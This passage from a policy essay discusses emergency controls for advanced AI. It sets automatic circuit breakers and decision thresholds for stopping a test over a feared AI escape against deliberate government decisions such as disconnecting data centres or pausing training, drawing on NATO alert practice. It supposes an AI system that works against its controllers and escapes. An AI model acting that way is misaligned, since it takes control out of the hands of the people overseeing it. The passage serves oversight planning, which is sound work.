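Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast, but deliberate, authorized steps against a system that is working against its controllers. The 1975 threshold (the harm from a false alarm, divided by that harm plus the loss avoided) helps show which measures suit an automatic trigger. If stopping a test needlessly does 1 point of harm and stopping a real escape in time prevents 99, the company should stop the test once the chance of an escape reaches 1 percent. If disconnecting several countries' data centers needlessly does 99 points of harm and would prevent the same loss, governments should wait until the chance reaches 50 percent. The points are invented, but false alarms and escalation, NATO's main reasons for rejecting automatic mobilization, hardly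 apply to a canceled test.

The lessons of NATO's experience apply to a pause on training, which would cost companies a great deal and which each rival could suspect the other of evading. Governments would probably reserve that decision for themselves, as NATO's members did with the alert measures that troubled them most. They could still settle beforehand who calls whom, what evidence each side may see and which law each would use, so that in a crisis the two leaders would only have to decide whether to pause.
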